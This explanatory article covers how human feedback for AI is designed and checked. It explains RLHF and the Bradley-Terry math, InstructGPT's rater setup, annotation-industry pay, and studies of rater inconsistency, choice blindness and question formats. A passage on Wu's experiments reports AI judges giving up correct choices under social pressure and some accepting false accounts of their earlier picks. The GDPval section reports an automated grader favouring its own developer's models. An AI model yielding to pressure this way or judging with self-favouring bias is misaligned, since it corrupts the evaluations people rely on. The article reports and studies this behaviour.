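# How human feedback for AI is designed, reviewed, contested and audited

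## How do human ratings reach an AI model?

Human feedback consists of people's judgements about a model's outputs, which developers use to train or measure models. Paid workers supply most of it. A rater (also called an annotator, labeller, evaluator or AI trainer) reads a model's outputs and compares, scores or criticises them. A reviewer checks the rater's work and can approve, correct or reject it. Developers still pay people to do this because no simple program can test whether a summary is clear or legal advice is sound.

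The best-known way for human ratings to reach a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer collects ratings, trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and then trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

### One task, from prompt to trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The question was who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL replied with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 replied that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and suggested checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The record of that choice (the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one) is a preference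 label. The label doesn't include the rater's reason. The rater may have known the right name, or may just have liked the longer and more careful reply.

In a commercial project a reviewer may now look at the label, and there may be more than one layer of such checks. Labels that survive go into a dataset with thousands of others, and the developer trains the reward model on it. This is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices:

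P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same prediction because the formula uses only the difference between scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

Training uses the same formula to infer scores from raters' choices. For each label, the training program computes the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, then adjusts the scores to make that choice more likely. The adjustment is larger when the choice was less expected. With the scores above, a rater who picks A widens the gap in proportion to 0.27 (one minus 0.73), while a rater who picks B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. These adjustments cancel out when 73 raters in 100 pick A. One careless label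 on an easy pair can therefore cancel the adjustments from several good ones.

The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters. The main model writes an answer to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. The main model therefore learns almost entirely from predicted ratings at this stage, and those predictions can be wrong.

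Developers subtract a penalty from the reward model's score when the model drifts from its starting point. The penalty is a constant, β, times the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely as before. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, so an answer that the reward model scored at 1.2 counts as 0.9. Some newer methods, the best known being Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the main model directly on the preference labels.

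### Ratings that only measure

Other ratings never enter training. To test InstructGPT, OpenAI took prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training and had raters compare different models' answers. The raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time (±3 points), a gap of about 1.7 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

A vote on a public leaderboard works much the same way. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers from unnamed models and picks one. The operator then uses all the votes to estimate a score for each model, rather than for each answer as a reward model does, and ranks the models by score.

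An expert usually grades an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria that often carry points. In an invented example, a psychiatrist tests a chatbot on the case of a patient who has suddenly stopped taking an antidepressant. The rubric gives 4 points for telling the patient to contact the prescriber, 3 for asking about suicidal thoughts and 3 for describing withdrawal symptoms. An answer that does everything except ask about suicidal thoughts gets 7 out of 10. The developer averages such grades over many cases to compare successive versions of the model. The grades don't change the model's weights, but the developer can use them to choose which version to release to the public.

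Using the same raters to train and evaluate a model is risky. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, warns that a good result may then show only that the model has learned to suit those raters, including their quirks. In 2022, OpenAI partly addressed this by hiring a second group of raters who had produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group.

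### Honest and informative feedback

Developers want the ratings they use for training or measurement to be both honest and informative, two properties that are easy to confuse. A rating is honest if it matches what the rater believes after making the expected effort. It is informative if it changes what one should believe about the quality being measured.

Suppose a developer thinks each of two answers has a 50% chance of being the factually correct one. If a rater who identifies the correct answer 80% of the time picks A, the developer should now be 80% confident in A. If the rater instead knows nothing about the subject and is right half the time, the developer's confidence should stay at 50%, even if the rater reads both answers carefully and reports sincerely which one seems right. A hundred equally uninformed raters would not change it either. A rater who reliably reports the opposite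 of the truth is dishonest, but their ratings are very informative to a developer who knows they do this.

The South African example shows that the usefulness of a rater's judgment depends on which quality is being rated. A rater who did not know the president's name could still give useful evidence about tone.

### How OpenAI set up labelling for InstructGPT

InstructGPT's three stages (human-written examples, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning) became the standard pipeline, as Liu and colleagues note. OpenAI described the human side in unusual detail. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It screened candidates with a test designed to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful text. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models*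 (2023), the researchers also labelled a small amount of data themselves and kept the candidates who agreed with them most. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the raters and the researchers.

The contractors wrote prompts, because early users of OpenAI's models rarely submitted instructions. They also wrote example answers for a first training set of about 13,000 prompts, and ranked between four and nine answers at a time for the reward model's dataset, which covered 33,000 prompts. Ranking saves effort because ordering four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and ordering nine yields 36. But comparisons from one ranking are closely related, and when the researchers shuffled them all together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the comparisons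 for a prompt in one batch fixed the problem.

OpenAI gave the raters detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The raters had to infer what the user wanted, though they could guess wrong, and skip prompts that were too unclear. They put helpfulness first when rating for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers say those two qualities were what they really cared about.

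The raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time, and OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time on an earlier summarisation project. The second group of raters agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, even though they had taken no screening test, which is a reason to be cautious about using agreement to measure how good raters are.

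Agreement was even lower in the 2019 project. The researchers agreed with the raters they had hired from Scale 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. The raters were picking the best of four texts, so random picks would have agreed 25% of the time.

The reward model predicted the choices of the raters it had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, about as often as those raters agreed with one another. Its accuracy was 69.6% for raters outside its training data. This was enough to change the language model a great deal. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

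### What has changed since

A feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, which beSpacific excerpted as *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, described the limits of preference labels. Training on people's grades produced chatbots that were very good at sounding smart but still too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, because a computer can test code by running it.

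Developers now use that kind of check wherever they can, for example on maths problems with known answers, in a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. People still do a lot of the work, but they do it earlier, by writing the problems and answer keys, and nobody has to rate the output. It is hard to write problems that the models can't yet solve. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, describes the experience of Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for the data company Surge AI. He constructs problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest ChatGPT and gets the answer in half an hour.

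Most professional work has no answer key, so developers pay practitioners to write rubrics. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), published by the Chinese portal 凤凰网 in 2026, describes a project where a contractor called Katya and several hundred others wrote sample prompts, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review, and nobody told Katya whose model the work was for.

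El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes a similar division of labour on a social-work project. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, is on a team of 40 that writes tasks based on fictional cases, such as drafting a pupil's developmental history from interview notes, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's responses. Once a rubric exists, people or another model can apply it to any number of answers.

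Models also produce preference labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares the two answers in place of a human rater, and people only write its instructions and check samples of its work. Some human raters also use AI to produce their labels without the developer's consent. A spokeswoman for Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, said that some contractors had been caught using AI to critique AI, as Mint reported in *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software partly to prevent this.

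### The workforce in 2026

Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI are the most prominent suppliers. Mercor began in 2023 as a platform for hiring engineers, then turned to supplying experts after AI developers kept asking for them. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announces a $750 million funding round at a $20 billion valuation and says that Mercor now sells ordinary businesses the same evaluation and training services it built for AI laboratories. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, also claims $3 billion in annualised gross revenue and more than 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. NDTV also reports that Scale was valued at about $29 billion when Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025, and that Forbes estimates Surge's value at about $24 billion.

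Headcounts are much harder to pin down because companies count different things. Mercor says its network has more than five million experts, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Earlier in the year, Foody had put the network at over 100,000. Mercor also says about 30,000 people work on the platform in a given week. The weekly figure is the most useful, and it roughly fits the company's claim to pay out over $4 million a day. At Mercor's stated average of $111 an hour, that comes to eight or nine hours a week for each active worker.

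Scale claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports in its profile *Surge AI* that Surge has about 50,000 contractors and 130 full-time employees, while Dagens PS relays a count in the hundreds of thousands. These totals can't be added together because many people sign up with several platforms. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale hosts on its website, adjusts for this overlap and estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from the work in 2024. Of the American raters surveyed, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, double the share in the US workforce, and 94% had other professional or academic commitments.

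Pay varies widely with the kind of work. The rates below come mostly from job advertisements, including Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* and those that CBS News cites in *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. The highest rate is from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
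|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer, all platforms | $31 | Dagens PS |
| Generalist writing questions, answers and evaluation materials | $50–60 | Mercor |
| Lawyer | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Doctor | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Psychiatry expert | up to $350 | CBS News |
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS |

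The $400 lawyer is an outlier. Mercor has given its own average as $105, $111 and about $125 at different times. These figures are three to four times the $31 that it calculates for AI trainers in general from public salary data. Outside the expert tier, earnings can fall far below the advertised rate. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found a company recruiting Swedish-speaking raters at €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn reported getting as little as €3.

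Workers' hourly earnings also depend on which hours are paid. A communications specialist whom Bianet interviewed for *Humans in the machine* enjoyed watching her earnings rise on a dashboard until the client cut the time allowed for each task. After that, she earned nothing for assignments that ran over.

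## What does a rating measure?

A developer can treat a preference label as information about the company's own standards, about a fact, or about what the public wants. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say which of these they want. That choice should determine who does the rating, how the developer checks the ratings, and how it combines conflicting ones.

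### Three roles for raters

Raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. Coyne calls this role "extension". For example, there is no correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, so a company can choose the style it prefers. It should then hire raters who tend to share its taste and test them on gold items, which are tasks whose answers the designers have already agreed on. A majority vote is usually enough to combine the ratings, because there is a single standard and any disagreement is noise. The designers can also overrule a rater whenever they like. InstructGPT mostly worked this way, as its designers acknowledged.

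Raters can instead give evidence about something the designers don't know. A developer needs people with medical knowledge, for example, to find out whether a chatbot recommended the right dose of a drug. Agreement among these raters is a useful check, and a majority vote can be more reliable than any one of them. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time.

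Ratings can also be evidence of a community's opinions, such as whether people find it offensive when a chatbot repeats the offensive words in a popular song. The raters should then be a representative sample of that community, and disagreement among them is no reason to distrust them. If 30% of them find the answer offensive, the developer should record that percentage, because a majority vote would record only that the answer is fine.

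Finally, raters can have authority, which means that their decision binds the developer. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the public should have a say in whether the chatbot answers. A lone contractor has no standing to decide this, but a randomly chosen, representative group might, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if the developer has agreed to accept its verdict. Removing raters who disagree with the designers, or with each other, would defeat the purpose. Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point for combining the votes, but thinks it needs a moral defence. Real examples are hard to find. Even in the two projects Coyne classes under authority, the developer still decides how to weigh each group of raters.

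Many projects mix these roles unintentionally. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's. To get extension, OpenAI could have asked "Which best fits company policy?" To get evidence, it could have asked "Would most people find this offensive?", and to get a decision, "Should the system be able to produce this?" Mixing roles can also mislead the public. If a developer picks raters because they agree with it, then presents the results as the community's view, it seems to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with people who had no real say in it.

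Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each quality, with raters, instructions and checks suited to it, but does not say how a developer should weigh the results against each other.

### Answers without a settled preference

Whatever the rater's role, the developer assumes that the rater has a judgement to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue, and that developers should check it before deciding how to combine ratings. They start with survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. Later researchers concluded that people often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists also found that people build preferences while answering, so "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different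 choices.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, and each shows one person's scores for the same exchange on different occasions.

| Type of response | What the person rated | Scores out of 100 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Repeat the item later and look for large swings that no plausible preference could explain |
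| Constructed preference: the rater builds one on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Reword the item without changing its meaning |
| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the user's prompt | 47, 1 | Reverse the order of the answers and look for scores that make no sense |
| Genuine preference | A model agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Check that the answer holds across time, wording, order and related questions |

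The last example is a genuine preference that hasn't fully settled, according to the researchers.

When raters choose between two answers, the researchers measure consistency as the share of repeated items on which a rater makes the same choice. A rater who guesses will score about 50%. On a 100-point scale, the researchers count two scores as the same if they are within 15 points of each other.

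These tests don't separate the types as cleanly as the table suggests. The "Hello" and Kanye West scores both came from repeating an item. The researchers distinguished the two cases by considering whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and they acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical ratings. The tests also don't detect when consistent raters understand the question differently from one another. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every test. To find the difference, the developer would have to interview the raters or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

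### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM and in PluriHarms, where 100 people scored prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, they report 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in the main text but 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, which fits the higher figure better.

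Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so stronger evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where someone gave different scores to exactly the same exchange with the same model. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. But they picked these cases because the scores were at least 15 points apart, so these cases don't show how common such contradictions are. PRISM's raters also scored each reply within a conversation, and the rest of the conversation may have affected the score.

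PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers used it to test the effect of wording. One researcher judged that three pairs of prompts had the same meaning. Raters' scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

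On average, raters scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher, so either the wording pushed their scores in one direction or they saw a difference in meaning that the researcher didn't. For a pair about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart, but the averages were only one point apart. Some of those raters might have changed their scores just as much if they had seen the same wording twice.

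The researchers then asked what would happen if a developer dropped its inconsistent raters. For this they used another measure, which they calculated for each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance of the same rater's scores on random sets of prompts

A rater whose scores have a variance of 300 on privacy prompts and 600 on random prompts gets a ratio of 0.5. The researchers averaged each rater's ratios across themes, split the raters at the median and simulated panels of five that voted on whether each prompt was harmful. Keeping only the more consistent half flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. These raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

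The 13.2-point shift in the mean rating that Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to filtering is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. In an appendix, they count 17 labels that flip when only the more consistent raters vote and 11 that flip when only the less consistent ones do, so some labels change whichever half the developer keeps.

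A bigger problem is that the measure compares scores for different prompts. A rater who gives 95 to every prompt about child safety looks very consistent, while one who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones looks less so. The results show that the choice of raters for a small panel can change which prompts count as harmful, but not that the raters whom the filter removed were unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

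### Swapping raters' choices in secret

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their answer. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which psychologists asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the one they picked for the other. People missed 87% of the swaps, an effect known as choice blindness.

Wu recruited 50 people through the research platform Prolific and had each of them compare 20 pairs of AI answers. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. After ten of the comparisons, Wu showed the participant one answer on a new page, presented it as the one they had selected and asked why. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's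 title "morning star" by linking it to Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu's second experiment tested fifteen AI models that a developer might use in place of human raters. Each model compared 200 pairs and explained its choices, and Wu then calmly and falsely told it that it had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could still read their earlier explanations, which made the false claim easy to spot. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Social pressure worked on almost all of the models. When Wu described a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider,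 the median model changed its answer 91% of the time.

In the third experiment, Wu measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu took 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on each version. Wu then tested the models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. The margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, halved when about 16% of training labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

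The Bradley-Terry formula explains why noisier labels should shrink the margin between two answers' scores, even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The formula gives a margin of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If someone now swaps 20% of the labels at random, A's share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, and the margin roughly halves to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. A still scores higher, so a smaller margin doesn't by itself mean that the model ranks answers badly.

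Wu also checked whether the damaged reward models chose worse answers. For each of 200 prompts, another model wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Wu judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The picks got worse as the share of swapped labels rose. Swapping half the labels at random removes all the information in them, so at that level the picks were inevitably no better than random. More worryingly, even the reward model trained on those labels gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the process was working.

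Which labels are wrong also matters. Swapping the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest nearly eliminated the margin, while swapping the 30% where they were furthest apart left it largely intact. Wu argues that swaps of people's choices are most likely to go unnoticed when the two answers are close, but the study's evidence for this comes from the AI judges.

### What an unstable choice can still show

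People can contradict themselves and still have a preference. Suppose a rater picks answer A with probability p each time they see a pair, independently of what they chose before. The chance that they make the same choice twice is:

P(same choice twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

If a rater independently chooses A over B with probability 0.75 each time, two of their choices will match 62.5% of the time. The rater will contradict themselves on more than a third of repeats, but many such labels together would still show the developer that A is better liked.

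Ghafouri and colleagues accept this and say that training on such weak preferences can be defensible. But they reply that the same statistics can also appear when raters have no preference, or when their answers vary because of things a model shouldn't learn, such as wording or the order of the options. Labels from raters who choose at random pull the score gap towards zero, which wastes the developer's money but favours neither answer. But if wording pushes most raters the same way, collecting more labels only makes the reward model more confident in the mistake.

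More elaborate statistical models can account for differences in how reliable raters are and how hard items are to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues don't dispute this, but they think the developer still has to know which kind of response a rating reflects, because it should leave out ratings that reflect non-attitudes but ask a better question when raters are constructing their preferences. They also argue that inattention alone doesn't explain inconsistent ratings, since the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. They concede that nobody has shown how common these problems are in the data developers use, or how much they harm the finished models.

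Raters seem more consistent when the difference between two answers is clear. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people to compare chatbot answers that used their personal information with answers that did not. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had first called it slightly better. If we ignore ties, the formula above gives 68% when people pick their favourite 80% of the time. The sample is too small to distinguish the 59% from chance, but the researchers still excluded the "slightly better" labels when they trained and tested their reward model.

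People who miss a swap may still have had a reason for their original choice. Wu analysed participants' written justifications for the 200 swapped answers and found that 34.5% matched the answer they had originally chosen, while only 21% matched the one they were shown. Most of the rest were too vague to match either. Many participants therefore seem to have remembered why they made their choice, even though they didn't object to the swap. Some may have noticed it and kept quiet.

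Wu replies that this makes no difference to the developer, which stores only the label. A rater who notices a wrong label and says nothing leaves it in the data. As an example of labels going wrong by accident, Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. But a rating platform normally stores the choice the rater made, and Wu never asked participants to make the same choice again, so a developer can't use the 91% figure to work out how many of its labels are wrong. The figure does suggest that asking raters to explain their earlier choices is a poor way to find the wrong labels.

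### Testing whether answers are stable

The simplest test of raters' consistency is to show them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't simply remember their answers. In their example, a project that pays $5,000 for 10,000 ratings spends another $250 on repeats. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to estimate consistency across a team but not to judge one person, because a rater whose true consistency is 70% could easily score from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats. Developers can also use the repeats to monitor effort.

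Testing the effect of wording takes more preparation, because someone has to write a second version that means the same thing. For example, "Is this response helpful?" could be reworded as "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not be a fair test, because it adds a criterion. As the PluriHarms results show, the developer should also repeat some items with identical wording to see how much scores vary anyway.

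An order check shows the same two answers with their positions reversed. Position can strongly affect choices between otherwise identical options. In a classic experiment that Wu describes, people comparing four identical pairs of stockings chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. Raters who read real AI answers may be less susceptible. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports no overall tendency to choose the first or second response, though opposite tendencies among individual raters could cancel out in the overall figure.

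Showing raters the same pair of responses again in reverse order tests both whether their ratings are consistent and whether order affects them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with ratings of how similar two responses were, on a five-point scale. Raters gave exactly the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference.

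How a developer should handle an unstable answer depends on the rater's role. If raters are extending the company's standards, the designers can decide the case themselves and add their decision to the instructions. If the question is about a fact, the developer needs someone who knows the answer. If the raters represent the public, some of them may have no view, and the developer should let them say so.

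## Which form of question draws out the most information?

Even a rater with a settled view can only report what the question allows. Suppose two models summarise a lease for a tenant. Summary A is clumsy but correct, while Summary B reads well but gives the notice period as two months instead of three. The table shows what one rater might record under each common form of question.

| Form | What the rater might record | What it leaves out |
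|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A is better | By how much, why, and whether both are bad |
| Graded preference | A is slightly better | The reason, and what this rater means by "slightly" |
| Numerical scale | A gets 6 out of 10, B gets 4 | The reason, and whether another rater's 6 means the same |
| Ranking, with two more summaries | C, A, B, D | The distances between them |
| Rubric | A has the right notice period and B doesn't | Anything not on the list |
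| Marked passage | "Two months" in B is wrong | Omissions, because there is nothing to mark |
| Written critique | B would make the tenant give notice a month late | A number that a reward model can learn from directly |

Developers often use pairwise choices to train reward models because raters don't have to share a scale. Unlike pairwise choices, scores can show when both answers are bad and let developers compare answers to different prompts.

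Some forms also offer "tie" and "cannot judge". A rater who picks "tie" has compared the answers and found them equally good, while one who picks "cannot judge" could not compare them. Suppose 100 people compare the lease summaries, but only 40 understand leases, and 36 of those choose A. If the other 60 have to guess, they will split about evenly, making the result about 66 to 34 and the Bradley-Terry score gap about 0.7. If they can pick "cannot judge" instead, the result is 36 to 4 and the gap is about 2.2. A "tie" button doesn't help if the 60 use it to mean "I don't know", because counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives 66 to 34 again.

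### Which pairs to show

The developer also decides which answers to put side by side. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a single choice carries this much information about the score gap, where p is the probability that the rater picks A:

information = p(1 − p)

The information in one choice between A and B is p(1 − p), where p is the share of raters who prefer A. It is 0.25 when raters split evenly and 0.09 when 90% of them agree. This information is the average squared adjustment that a vote makes to the gap between the two scores during training. When 90% of raters prefer A, a vote for A moves the gap in proportion to 0.1 and a vote for B moves it in proportion to 0.9, so the average is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. After n independent choices, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n × p(1 − p)). A hundred choices give a standard error of 0.20 for the evenly matched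 pair and 0.33 for the lopsided one, which would need about 278 choices to reach 0.20.

Pairs with an obvious winner therefore yield little information. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested Swiss InfoGain, a method for avoiding such pairs. It is based on Swiss chess tournaments, where players with similar scores meet in each round. The first round pairs items at random. After each round, the program updates the items' estimated scores, uses them to predict p for possible pairs, and shows raters the pairs with the highest p(1 − p). It stops when no informative pairs remain.

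A simulation tested the method on 100 items with known true values and measured how closely the estimates tracked them. Random pairs analysed with Bradley-Terry needed more than 17,500 comparisons to beat the accuracy that Swiss InfoGain reached with fewer than 2,500, a reduction of about 86%. Another part of the paper implies that Swiss InfoGain used only about 550, so the exact reduction is unclear. Ordinary Swiss pairing, which matches items with the closest scores, was also more accurate than random pairs when comparisons were scarce.

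The experiment used only simulated raters, which made their choices by much the same formula that the method used to pick the pairs. The method also needs the results of one round before it can choose pairs for the next, whereas a developer can prepare random pairs in advance. It seems best suited to ranking many models, or many answers to one prompt. A reward model's dataset usually has only a few answers to each of thousands of prompts, and it makes little sense to ask a rater to compare answers to different prompts, such as a lease summary and a poem.

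Raters are also least reliable on close pairs, and the formula doesn't distinguish between raters who are guessing and a pair that is evenly matched. Wrong labels on these pairs did the most damage in Wu's experiment. A developer who concentrates on close pairs will therefore probably need to spend some of the savings on extra raters for each pair.

### Scores, choices and tone

Different forms of question can lead the same people to opposite conclusions. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected both scores and pairwise choices for the same answers, and the two conflicted about 60% of the time. Raters tended to give higher scores to denser answers but to favour accuracy when they compared two answers directly. Models trained on choices did better than models trained on scores when evaluators made choices, but not when they gave scores. A developer who uses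 one form for both training and testing may therefore overestimate how much the model has improved.

Asking raters to look specifically for errors doesn't fully stop a confident tone from swaying them. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Raters under-reported factual errors in the assertive answers.

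Order effects are easier to handle, because the developer can show each pair in both orders and average the results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that the benchmark Arena-Hard v2 does this with an automated judge. With human raters, this doubles the cost unless different people see the two orders.

### GDPval: choosing between finished pieces of work

Two of OpenAI's benchmarks show how developers use these forms with experts. The first, GDPval, relies on pairwise choices. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI recruited professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task went through at least three human reviews. For the 220 published tasks, other members of the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Axios'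 *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that these graders used detailed rubrics, but the headline result is only whether the model won, tied or lost.

OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each of seven models. Each comparison took over an hour, so the 1,980 for a single model would take one person about a year of full-time work. To save money, OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. Two graders counted as agreeing fully if they gave the same verdict, half if only one called a tie, and not at all if they picked opposite sides. On this measure, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time and with the automated grader 66% of the time. The automated grader did worse on OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

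The experts also had to explain their choices, and OpenAI learned from their explanations what to fix, which it could not have learned from win rates alone. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost by failing to follow instructions. OpenAI then prompted GPT-5 to check its work, including how each page looked. This got rid of the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

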